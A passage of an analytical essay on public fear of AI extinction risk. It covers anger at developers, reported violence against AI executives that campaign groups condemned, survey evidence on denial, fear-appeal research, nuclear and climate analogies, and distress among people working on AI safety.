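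The contributor claimed both that developers deserve the anger and that it does some good. There is a reasonable case that they deserve it. Someone who drives home drunk has wronged the other people on the road even if he hits nobody, because he had no right to gamble with their lives. AI companies didn't ask the public to accept the risk either. The accusation is more serious if the developers know about the danger. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all".

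Developers who share the fear often say that someone less careful would build the technology if they didn't. That could excuse a company that makes the outcome safer, but every company in the race can say it about the others, and they can't all be right. Hamiel, by contrast, is angry with these companies because he thinks they are trying to raise money by scaring people about a danger that is almost certainly imaginary.

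It is less clear whether anger does any good. The contributor admitted that it divides people into camps, can lead to violence and makes objective analysis harder. Another participant replied that knowing what is true matters more than being motivated, and a third agreed that truthfulness should take priority whenever the two conflict.

Research on emotion gives this reply some support. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and angry people made optimistic ones. They linked this difference to the sense of certainty and control that comes with anger. If the same is true of AI, outrage may feel better than dread partly because an angry person starts to see the danger as something people can control. She may be right, since identifiable people are building these systems and could stop. But she could become too sure that her own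 campaign will work, or stop distinguishing reckless companies from those that take precautions.

### An attack and a threat

Two people linked to this fear have been accused of violence or of threatening it. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026), Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, travelled to San Francisco to kill the chief executive of an AI company. The chief executive was Altman. Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 Moreno-Gama threw a Molotov cocktail at the executive's home, then went to the company's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down. Police found a document on him that called for killing AI executives and, as Fortune (2026) reported from the criminal complaint, discussed "our impending extinction".

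Nobody was hurt. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that his lawyer said he was experiencing acute psychosis at the time, and that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

The earlier case involved a founder of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. In November 2025, callers told police that he was threatening to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to money. During the dispute, he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The group removed him, and he was still missing in April, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

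Campaign groups immediately condemned the attack on Altman's home. The president of an organisation that funds PauseAI called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that none explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one, and that he had no role in the group. Stop AI said he had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

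Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* made a similar argument after the threat to OpenAI's offices. PauseAI argues that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because frightened people look for a way to act and those on their own have nobody to restrain them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology, and thought that ignoring their concerns could breed resentment.

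Two cases can't show which of them is right, or how likely any other worried person is to become violent. If the defence is correct about the psychosis, illness may explain more of the April attack than the argument about AI does.

In remarks reported by Futurism, Émile Torres said that someone can be committed to nonviolence and still hold beliefs that incline people to think that "maybe any measure might be justifiable". Kagan raised a similar worry about Scheffler's weights, which lacked a separate rule against doing harm. Campaigners who refuse violence on principle already have such a rule.

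### Whether people reject the argument because they cannot bear it

People who accept the argument also get frustrated with those who don't, and many of them think others disbelieve it because it is too upsetting to accept. PauseAI says that most people first react to AI existential risk with "a mix of ridicule, denial and disbelief". Taking the warnings seriously would mean giving up the beliefs that sensible people are in charge, that technology stays under control, and that one's children will grow old. So people look for other reasons why scientists might be worried, such as money or attention. PauseAI thinks these explanations appeal to people mainly because they are comforting. It also cites normalcy bias, the tendency to assume in a crisis that life will go on as usual. During the attacks of 11 September 2001, it says, survivors waited an average of six minutes before leaving the towers,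 and about 1,000 people shut down their computers first.

PauseAI's best evidence comes from the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who took years to accept the warnings. He said that he "didn't want to think too much about it" and that it is very hard for the ego to accept that decades of one's own work might be dangerous. Bengio knows his own motives better than anyone else does, but people who change their minds tend to look for something that had held them back. His account also isn't evidence about researchers who did think hard and remained unconvinced. Some of PauseAI's other explanations don't involve denial. For example, every previous prediction that the world would end has been wrong, and someone who doubts a new one for that reason is reasoning from experience.

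In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found in a survey that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then asked 1,101 American adults, recruited through the online platform Prolific, whether they agreed and why. Researchers sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one comment could fall into several.

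| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The most common reason, that other priorities matter more, is hard to explain as denial. Many of these respondents named nuclear war or climate change as the greater danger, and one thought the environment would make humanity extinct "way way sooner" than AI could. Someone who writes that can plainly contemplate extinction. Younger respondents were more likely than older ones to mention other priorities (43.3% versus 27.8%). The wording of the statement probably encouraged this answer by inviting people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some may have objected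 only to the comparison and would still support action on AI.

The comments may also be out of date, because people wrote them in 2023. One respondent argued that the danger must be far off because Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message, and another thought that AI might become a concern "in a few years". Those who disagreed because they thought AI was too weak may since have changed their minds or found a different reason.

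Some of them could still be in denial. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they hold a view and may make up a reason when a survey asks for one. Someone who can't bear the thought of dying is unlikely to give that as their reason. A better test would vary how frightening the claim is without changing the evidence for it. Researchers could tell half the participants that experts have a promising plan and the other half that nobody does. If people deny what they can't bear, those told there is no plan should rate the danger as less likely. Researchers would have to hide the plan's drawbacks or keep them equal between the groups, because solution aversion might otherwise produce the difference.

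Even if the test favoured denial, that would not be evidence that AI is dangerous. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and people would find the thought of extinction unbearable whether or not AI is dangerous. Similarly, a doctor cannot work out whether a lump is malignant from a terrified patient's refusal to believe that it is.

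Learning about someone's motive can only change how much weight their opinion deserves. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance that the risk is real, and then hears an expert dismiss it. She thinks an expert is twice as likely to dismiss the risk if it isn't real, so she lowers her estimate to about 18%. Later she learns that this expert would have dismissed the risk whatever the evidence was. She should then ignore the expert's opinion and go back to 30%, but she has no reason to go higher.

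The same applies to Hamiel's explanations for fear of AI. If films and flattery explain why a particular person expects extinction, that person's fear is poor evidence of the danger, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

PauseAI asks its supporters to be kind to people in denial, who are neither stupid nor doing it on purpose. A sceptic who has offered a considered objection may resent even this kindness, because supporters are treating her argument as a symptom of denial.

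## Whether dread leads people to act or to turn away

PauseAI believes that many people dismiss the risk argument because they can't bear it, but it also publicises frightening facts in the hope that people will join its protests. Fear could have both effects. Health campaigners have argued since the 1950s over whether a picture of a diseased lung makes smokers quit or look away, and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments to find out. They have done very little of this research on AI, so the best evidence comes from studies of other dangers.

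### Threat first, then efficacy

The American communication researcher Kim Witte proposed an explanation called the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behavior by showing them a danger. Witte went through the model step by step in *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995).

People who hear about a danger first judge how bad it would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they take no further interest. Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, is one example. In 1988, American officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but few people bothered, because they thought the gas was less dangerous than it is and that their homes had less of it than average.

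If the danger seems serious, people become frightened and consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). Someone who fears skin cancer will buy sunscreen if she trusts it, but if she thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help, she will try to control her fear instead. She may put cancer out of her mind, decide that the warning was exaggerated, or react against whoever gave it. In this model, the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they deal with the danger or only with their fear.

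Witte calls the moment when threat begins to outweigh efficacy the critical point. A person with moderate confidence may take more and more precautions as a danger grows, until it suddenly seems insurmountable and she gives up. To predict who has passed this point, Witte subtracts the threat score from the efficacy score. In one invented example about AIDS, a person who scores 22 for threat and 7 for efficacy ends up with −15, so the model predicts avoidance. With the same threat score and an efficacy score of 23, the result is +1, and the model predicts condom use.

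In two pilot studies with students, Witte converted both scores to show how far each student was above or below the group's average before applying the formula. About half of any group will then get a positive result, even if everyone in it feels helpless. The formula can therefore show who feels more capable than their classmates, but not the point at which people in general give up.

Someone who accepts the case for AI risk and knows of nothing useful to do faces a high threat with low efficacy. The model predicts that she will avoid the subject, play it down or turn on the people who raised it. That fits the denial PauseAI describes, but not someone who reads forecasts until two in the morning, neither reducing the danger nor avoiding the subject.

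The model also fits poorly with dangers that one person can't avert alone. Witte lists reactor accidents and fallout from nuclear weapons among the risks with high threat and low efficacy, and suggests that people who angrily protest against a reactor near their homes are controlling their fear. But a neighbour can't make a reactor safe by herself, so protest may be the most effective thing she can do. The same is true of AI. A researcher who counted every angry protest as a way of coping with fear would miss much of what the public could do about the danger.

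### What frightening messages do

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations toward what they recommended. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. This effect is modest, but it could matter in a public campaign that reaches millions of people.

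The evidence supported part of Witte's model. Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired, although some versions of the theory predict that they will when the message lacks an efficacy statement. They also found no sign that very frightening messages work better or worse than moderately frightening ones. That comparison used only 21 samples and had a wide margin of error, so there could still be a point at which more fear starts to do harm.

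These averages can't show how many people turned away. If a message made six people in ten a little more willing to act and one in ten unwilling to hear more, the average would still be positive. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, looked at avoidance as well as action and found that strong fear combined with weak efficacy produced the most defensive reactions. So the part of the model about avoidance has some support, even though frightening messages usually do some good on balance.

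Which kind of efficacy people lack also matters. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two kinds in 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they included a statement that the recommended action works and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people that they could carry out the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with the assurance and 0.31 without). Only one of the 84 papers had varied the two kinds of information independently, so the result needs confirming. If it holds, it is a problem for AI campaigners, because people lack the kind of efficacy that seems to matter more. Almost anyone can phone a politician or sign a petition, but people doubt that doing so makes extinction any less likely.

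Other evidence suggests that the effect would be smaller for AI. Four fifths of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín studied were about health, and the 11 comparisons on environmental topics had an average effect of just 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked about twice as well for things people do once, such as getting vaccinated, as for things they must keep doing. Karnofsky asked for vigilance that people must keep up for years.

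Researchers also know much more about what people intend than about what they do. The review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covered 54 articles, only one of which had measured whether people got vaccinated. That article found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. Researchers measured how frightened people felt in only 71 of the 248 samples in *Appealing to Fear*. The experiments are good evidence that frightening leaflets and films can persuade people, but they reveal little about dread that has lasted for two years.

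### When most of the problem is out of reach

People may be less willing to do good when they are thinking about all the good they can't do. In one experiment, people were less willing to send clean water that could save 4,500 lives to a refugee camp of 250,000 people than to a camp of 11,000, even though it would save the same number in either camp.

Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015), in *Pseudoinefficacy*, found a similar effect with much smaller numbers. They asked Americans to imagine giving money to a starving child and to rate, from 0 to 100, the "warm glow" they would feel. People who rated several versions gave an average of 53.6 when they saw the child alone. The average fell to 49.6 when they also saw a child they couldn't help, and to 45.4 when they saw six. The researchers call this pseudoinefficacy because people feel less effective even though their gift would do just as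 much good.

Bad feelings from any source may reduce the warm glow of helping. When Västfjäll and colleagues replaced the six other children with plain shapes, the warm glow didn't fall. When they used unpleasant pictures unrelated to poverty, such as a shark, it fell about as much as it had with the children.

The evidence about giving is thinner. Swedish students who had just earned 70 kronor were willing to donate an average of 26.5 to one named child, but only 20.2 when the money would go to one of two children. Not knowing which of the two they would help may have put some of them off. The other experiments measured only feelings.

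If the effect extends to AI, a person who could make catastrophe slightly less likely might lose heart when she thinks about the danger that would remain, even though her contribution would be worth just as much. She also has less warm glow to lose, because a donor can picture the child she is feeding, while someone who lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million will never meet a person who would otherwise have died. And the remaining danger threatens the same people she is trying to protect, so it is harder to put out of her mind than the hunger of strangers a donor cannot feed.

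### Nuclear war

Fear of nuclear war is the closest precedent for public fear of human extinction. In the University of Michigan's yearly survey of American high-school seniors, the share who often worried about nuclear war rose from about 7% in the mid-1970s to about 31% in 1982. Around a third agreed that nuclear or biological weapons would probably wipe out mankind within their lifetime.

The psychiatrists William Beardslee and John Mack reported in 1982 on more than 1,000 students, many of whom described fear and hopelessness about the future. But they hadn't chosen the students at random, and they asked directly in some questions how nuclear weapons had affected the students' plans, so a teenager who had hardly thought about the bomb could easily find something to write. The Michigan survey is better evidence of how common the worry was, because a national sample answered the same questions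 each year, but it is weaker evidence of how deeply the worry affected anyone.

Most adults seem to have carried on as usual under the threat of nuclear war. When the psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed the research in 1987, she found that the typical American expected a nuclear war to be horrific and didn't expect to survive one, but seldom thought about it and did nothing to prevent it. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton attributed this response to what he called psychic numbing. Many of the Hiroshima survivors he interviewed in 1962 told him that they had stopped feeling anything while people died around them, and he later argued that whole societies living under the nuclear threat go through a milder form of this numbing.

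Numbing is a persuasive explanation for the survivors, who had seen things nobody could bear to feel fully. It is much harder to establish for a commuter in Ohio, who may be numb, but may also think war is unlikely or have decided that worrying wouldn't help. He would look equally calm in all three cases, and Lifton's theory gives no simple way to tell them apart.

The Buddhist scholar and activist Joanna Macy built a practice on a similar idea. From the late 1970s she ran workshops on despair, where people talked openly about their grief, fear and anger over the state of the world before they discussed what to do. Macy thought that suppressing these feelings uses up energy and that expressing them frees people to act. Many participants said it had worked for them. But people who sign up for such a workshop have already decided not to look away, and they might have become more active without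 it.

Research on activists fits the idea of efficacy better than that of numbing. In 1983 the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear campaigners with survivalists, who were preparing to live through a nuclear war. The campaigners tended to believe that citizens could prevent such a war, and the survivalists tended to believe that people could survive one, so each group was doing what it thought would work. However, they may have become confident after they started acting, since people who spend their weekends collecting signatures have reason to want to believe that signatures matter.

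### Climate change

Researchers have studied fear about the climate in far more people. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil and the United States. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change and 56% thought humanity was doomed. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives.

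The last figure, 45%, is the most alarming, but it covers a wide range of people. Hickman and colleagues counted anyone who reported an effect on at least one part of life, such as sleeping, eating or having fun. That could include both a student who sometimes feels gloomy on a hot day in February and one who has stopped going to lectures. The survey also didn't follow people over time, so it can't show whether worry led them to act.

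People can worry about the climate every day without it impairing their work, sleep or friendships. In 2020, Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia published a scale that measures impairment more directly, with statements about losing sleep, crying and struggling to concentrate because of climate change. In their American samples, people with higher scores were not noticeably more likely to do things such as save energy. This suggests that severe distress is not just a stronger form of the concern that makes people act.

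Larger studies have since found some connection between distress about the climate and action. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues surveyed more than 12,000 people in 32 countries and reported in 2022 that people who felt more negative emotion about the climate had poorer mental wellbeing in 31 countries. They were also more likely to behave in environmentally friendly ways in 24 countries, but to take part in activism in only 12. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 94 studies covering about 170,000 people, Clara Kühner and colleagues also found that people with more climate anxiety tended to have lower wellbeing and to do more about the climate.

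These studies mostly measured anxiety and action at the same time, so they don't establish that people need some anxiety to act. Anxiety may have led people to act, but activists may also have become more anxious because they spend so much time reading about climate change. Or people who care a great deal may be both more anxious and more active. If the last explanation is right, a therapist could relieve a campaigner's distress without making her less committed. To find out, researchers would need to change people's anxiety and then track what they do over the following months.

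### What people say about AI and what they do

The best experiments on public reactions to AI risk tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran them between February and June 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like *The New York Times*.

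The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who read them rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The effect did not recur in the larger third experiment. Even people who had just read about human extinction thought the present harms were more likely.

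Hoes and Gilardi also gave some participants a petition for responsible AI development, which came closer to testing action, but their main results are about beliefs. Participants answered right after reading the headlines, and nobody checked a week later whether the headlines had disturbed anyone's sleep or led anyone to write to a politician.

Many Americans tell pollsters that they fear AI. In an October 2025 YouGov survey, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of people losing control of it. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, according to SmarterArticles, a blog about why a frightened majority has done so little. After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for POLITICO. Of these, 17% thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20%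 saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Almost half wanted a pause in AI development, and 31% wanted it to continue.

These polls don't show that the people who expect catastrophe are the ones using chatbots. If 60% of adults used chatbots, at least 13% of adults would have to be both users and believers, but all the other believers could be non-users. The two polls also don't support SmarterArticles' suggestion that belief rose after the resignation, because someone can see a moderate risk that AI will "someday" destroy humanity without thinking it likely.

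Some of the evidence of inaction is also weaker than it seems. SmarterArticles points out that AI was missing from the worries Gallup reported in March 2026, but AI wasn't among the 16 issues Gallup asked about. The blog also cites a march in London that drew about 300 people, which PauseAI called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. That is a small turnout for a threat to everyone, but the march took place in February, more than six months before the resignation, so it can't show how people responded to the September warnings.

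Even so, flaws in the polls can't explain the gap between 53% of a country and a few hundred marchers. Part of the reason may be that people answer a survey question when asked and then go back to their day. "Somewhat likely" can mean 60% to one person and "I've heard clever people say so" to another. Neither has to act on the answer, and someone who has never thought about the question can still tick a box.

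Someone can also sincerely say that AI may destroy humanity and feel no duty to act. Such a duty depends on other beliefs too, and she may not hold them all. She may think that nothing she does will make a difference, that the government will step in, or that the people who built the technology should fix it. If she thinks catastrophe is fifty years away, she may feel about it roughly as she feels about her own death, which is certain but rarely troubles her from day to day.

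Using a chatbot doesn't contradict the belief that AI could cause human extinction. A woman who fears AI doesn't noticeably change the risk by asking one to draft an email instead of writing it herself, and she may still want a law that applies to everyone. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, found that 63% of American adults supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023. They compare such gaps between attitude and behaviour to recycling, which many people vote to make compulsory although few did it by choice. They think people asked whether their attitude or their behaviour should guide policy would often choose their attitude.

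A poll will not distinguish between people who avoid the subject out of fear, people who are indifferent and people who think they can't do anything about it. Witte's model suggests telling them apart by offering all of them something that would plainly help. Those who are frightened or feel powerless should become more interested, but those who are indifferent should ignore the offer, as most Americans ignored the radon test.

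### Where the comparisons break down

That test would be difficult to run for AI because nobody can offer an equivalent of the radon test. A person worried about the climate can fly less, insulate her house or eat less beef. Each has a tiny effect on the world's temperature, but scientists can estimate it and agree on its direction. Partial success also counts, because two degrees of warming is better than three. In the climate studies, anxiety is linked most strongly to small everyday choices, and people worried about AI have few of those to make. Giving up chatbots might send a company a faint signal, but it would hardly change how the company trains its next model.

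Nuclear war is a better comparison in this respect, because people could not reduce the danger by changing what they bought. But the antinuclear movement had a short demand, that the superpowers freeze their arsenals, and about a million people came to a rally in New York in June 1982. The public had also seen photographs of Hiroshima, and each superpower knew roughly how many missiles the other had. Campaigners for a pause in AI have a demand that is nearly as short, but they must first persuade people that the danger exists, and then explain which systems a pause would cover and how anyone would verify it.

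Informed people also disagree about what would make AI safer. Some people who fear AI think the most careful company should build it first, and others think nobody should build it at all, whereas hardly anyone believes that burning more coal would cool the planet. When experts recommend opposite things, a worried citizen can't get much sense of response efficacy, the belief that a recommended action would work. The technology she fears may also help her do her job or understand a medical diagnosis, which nuclear warheads never did for anyone.

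For these reasons, the research on climate and nuclear war probably overestimates how readily fear of AI will lead the general public to act. Some people who work on AI, however, can change how a system is trained, refuse a project or study how to make it safer. If efficacy keeps frightened people from turning away, those who work on AI should be the group most likely to act.

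## Distress among people who work on the risk, and its effect on their work

Unlike most people who are frightened by AI risk, those who work on it might be able to do something about it, and this helps some of them. When Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed people in such jobs for his 2026 appearance on the 80,000 Hours podcast, some said their anxiety had fallen once they started working on the problem. A couple complained that the question about how hard the work had been on their mental health had no option for saying it had helped. One of them said the work had largely cured their hopelessness. But most respondents found the work psychologically difficult, and nearly half had considered doing less of it or giving it up.

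### The 2026 survey

The survey covered people who work on existential risk, on animal welfare and on building the effective altruism community. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Respondents marked which psychological difficulties on a list they had experienced in their work, and the median number marked was six.

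| Difficulty | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Feelings of guilt | 56% |
| Worry or anxiety about work | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to work | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

People with imposter syndrome secretly fear that they aren't good enough for their position and got it by mistake. Burnout usually means exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of accomplishment after prolonged stress at work, but respondents decided for themselves whether they had it. The 59% could therefore include both people who have lost some enthusiasm and people who can no longer work.

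Of those who answered, 52% said that these difficulties harmed their effectiveness or productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. But few appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. When Luisa Rodriguez, the podcast's host, expressed surprise and asked whether the questionnaires had missed something, Greenberg replied that work can be very hard on people without causing either disorder. That is plausible, since a person can feel guilty on every holiday and lie awake over a report but still enjoy her friends and do her job. One respondent said that "no amount of work registers as enough" because the world's need is effectively unlimited.

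The survey can't show how common any of this is in the field. People who struggle with their work have more reason to fill in a survey about struggling. If those with burnout were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a result of 59% would mean that 42% of the field had it, or 32% if they were three times as likely. The bias could also run the other way, because exhausted people may ignore surveys and the most distressed may already have left. If people with burnout were half as likely to respond, the true figure would be 74%.

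Even a random sample of 80 people could easily be off by ten percentage points in either direction, so the order of imposter syndrome, burnout, guilt and anxiety in the table means very little.

The list probably raised the numbers. When respondents described their difficulties in their own words, about 9% mentioned fear of death, while 22% chose it from the list. About 13% wrote about loneliness or trouble with other people, while 32% chose loneliness from the list and 28% chose trouble with other people. People may select something that bothers them occasionally, but they are more likely to write about what bothers them most.

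The published figures also combine people who work on AI with people who work on factory farming. The two groups may be distressed for different reasons, since animals in factory farms are suffering now and an AI catastrophe may never happen. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether either group is more distressed than nurses or junior lawyers of the same age.

### The stakes or the job

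The obvious explanation for the distress is that people who work on the risk think about extinction all day. Rodriguez described how this strains ordinary life. People can feel guilty about taking an evening off. They can believe that their work has enormous stakes and also worry that they are wrong about AI and wasting their careers. Friends and relatives may think they are alarmist or have joined a cult.

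Some people in these circles suspect that working conditions cause the distress. They argue that AI safety resembles other workplaces where ambitious young people work long hours, compete for status and don't know whether they will have a job next year. Many newcomers start on fellowships that last a few months and then have to apply for an extension, a grant or another fellowship. Someone who has to prove herself again every four months could feel like an imposter even if she never thought about extinction. People in the field may also prefer to blame the stakes because that is more flattering than blaming a short contract.

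Early academic careers are the natural comparison because they are similarly insecure but rarely involve work on existential risk. In 2017 Katia Levecque and colleagues reported that 32% of 3,659 doctoral students in Flanders were at risk of a common psychiatric disorder, a much higher rate than among highly educated people in general. The risk was higher among students whose work was very demanding, gave them little control or conflicted with family life. In 2021 Emily Satinsky and colleagues combined earlier studies and estimated that 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression and 17% had such symptoms of anxiety. In a 2020 *Nature* survey of more than 7,000 postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate), 51% said they had considered leaving science because their work was affecting their mental health.

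The *Nature* result is the closest match to anything Greenberg's team asked. It is slightly higher than their 45%, even though their question also counted people who had only considered cutting back. But both surveys' respondents were self-selected, so a difference of a few points is not meaningful. The 54% who reported anxiety or worry are less comparable still with Satinsky's 17%, because choosing "anxiety" from a list requires much less than meeting a clinical threshold. Greenberg's respondents may have lower rates of clinical disorders than PhD students.

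The academic research shows that an ordinary bad job can cause distress on this scale, but not that bad jobs cause it among people who work on AI risk. Many of them have better pay and better-funded employers than a typical postdoc. Others have even shorter contracts than a postdoc's, and nobody seems to have counted how many people are in each group.

Working conditions at the companies that build AI are punishing enough to explain why some staff are tired, even without worry about extinction. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026) relays BBC interviews in which some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described working more than 90 hours a week during pushes that lasted for weeks. A former technical employee of OpenAI reported working at least 70 hours most weeks, with regular crisis meetings and "super cut-throat" performance reviews.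 Workers at Meta described late nights, weekend shifts and sudden transfers to AI teams that they could refuse only by resigning. Amin Shali, who left Google in May, said that failing computer systems had kept engineers up at night and that his sleep and health had improved since he left.

The stakes may still make such conditions easier to impose. In 2009 Stuart Bunderson and Jeffery Thompson published a study of zookeepers, many of whom felt they were born to care for animals. Those with a stronger sense of calling found their work more meaningful, but they were also more likely to see it as a moral duty and to sacrifice pay, comfort and free time for it, so employers could exploit them more easily. Someone who believes her work could help prevent extinction has at least as much reason to accept a bad contract or a seventy-hour week. In that case the stakes and the job would both be causes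 of distress, and improving the job would help even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

The stakes might wear people down even when their hours are reasonable. One manager who works closely with people across AI safety suspects that burnout is high even among those who don't work the longest hours, because they find it hard to justify putting the subject aside. Putting it aside is harder still in the San Francisco Bay Area. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has been shocked on visits to find that people there couldn't hold a conversation about anything except AI, even at parties. One newcomer arrived there well connected and ready for a major change of life. Colleagues talked about AI safety over lunch, and housemates worked on AI too. The newcomer burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career.

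Researchers could learn more by comparing colleagues who have the same contract, hours and manager but different estimates of the risk. If the stakes themselves contribute to distress, those with higher estimates should be more distressed, though anxiety can also raise a person's estimate. Researchers could also follow people as they move from a short fellowship to a permanent job, which would greatly improve their job security but might barely change their beliefs about AI.

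### What strain does to the work

The therapists Rodriguez consulted said that as people spend longer on these problems, the constant sense of emergency can turn into burnout. Some of their patients alternate between the two, working as hard as they can and neglecting everything else until they collapse, then starting again. One survey respondent described swinging from frantic, anxious effort to burnout and procrastination.

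John Pencavel's 2014 study of British munitions workers in the First World War helps show how much such a person loses. The workers' output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week and more slowly after that. At 70 hours, they produced little more than at 56.

Suppose a safety researcher follows the same pattern, working 70 hours a week for eight weeks and then managing only ten hours a week for the next four. She averages 50 hours a week, but if her 70-hour weeks produce only what 56-hour weeks would, she gets no more done over the three months than a colleague who works a steady 41 hours a week. These figures are only a rough guide, because research isn't much like filling shells and researchers can have ideas outside working hours. Tired researchers may do worse than the comparison suggests, since a mistake in an experiment can mislead everyone who relies on the result,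 while a munitions worker's mistake affects one shell.

Working intensely for a short period makes sense when the work loses its value after a deadline. If a company will release a model in two weeks, a tester does more good by finding a flaw before the release than by finding it a month later. But when companies release one model after another, the next deadline may come before she has recovered from the last.

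Long hours can also be a way to win respect. Greenberg thinks that some people in these communities believe they will earn it by working hardest or doing the most good, and that they compete to exhaust themselves even after people stop admiring them for it. Rodriguez admitted that she wanted to work harder partly to help, but also so that people would admire her and her manager would think of her as a good student. More visible effort serves this purpose better, since colleagues can see who answers messages at midnight but may need years to find out whose research was worth doing.

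Rodriguez connected her guilt to another motive, which she found embarrassing. She liked to think she might be one of the few people who could make a difference, and this made every hour of rest seem like a serious loss. Greenberg, who also likes to feel special, thought the wish to feel special gives some people the nerve to attempt something great but can also interfere with doing good. He adapted the drowning child thought experiment, imagining three would-be rescuers who knock each other over because each wants to be the one who saves the child.

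Stress may also make people worse at choosing what to work on. In a 1987 experiment, Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems with no time limit and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they looked through them less systematically. This result may not apply to fear that lasts for months rather than an hour. But if it does, a worried researcher could settle on the first promising project, or the first explanation for a model's odd behaviour, and miss a better one.

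Disagreements can also narrow the judgement of people who work on the risk. According to Rodriguez's therapists, some patients have lost touch with close friends because they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive or whether a decent person can work for a company such as OpenAI. Someone who thinks a colleague's mistake might help to end the world can easily conclude that the colleague is reckless or selfish, and she then loses a person who could have told her that she was wrong.

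Greenberg also warned that people who have to justify everything by its usefulness start to deceive themselves. They say they see their friends because it makes them more productive, when in fact they love them. This self-deception may be harmless when it is about friendships, but it matters more when they have to decide whether their own project is useful or they just enjoy it.

We don't know how much these difficulties harm people's work. The 52% who thought theirs did were judging their own performance, and people with imposter syndrome are likely to judge themselves harshly. No study has compared the quality of safety research by distressed and undistressed people.

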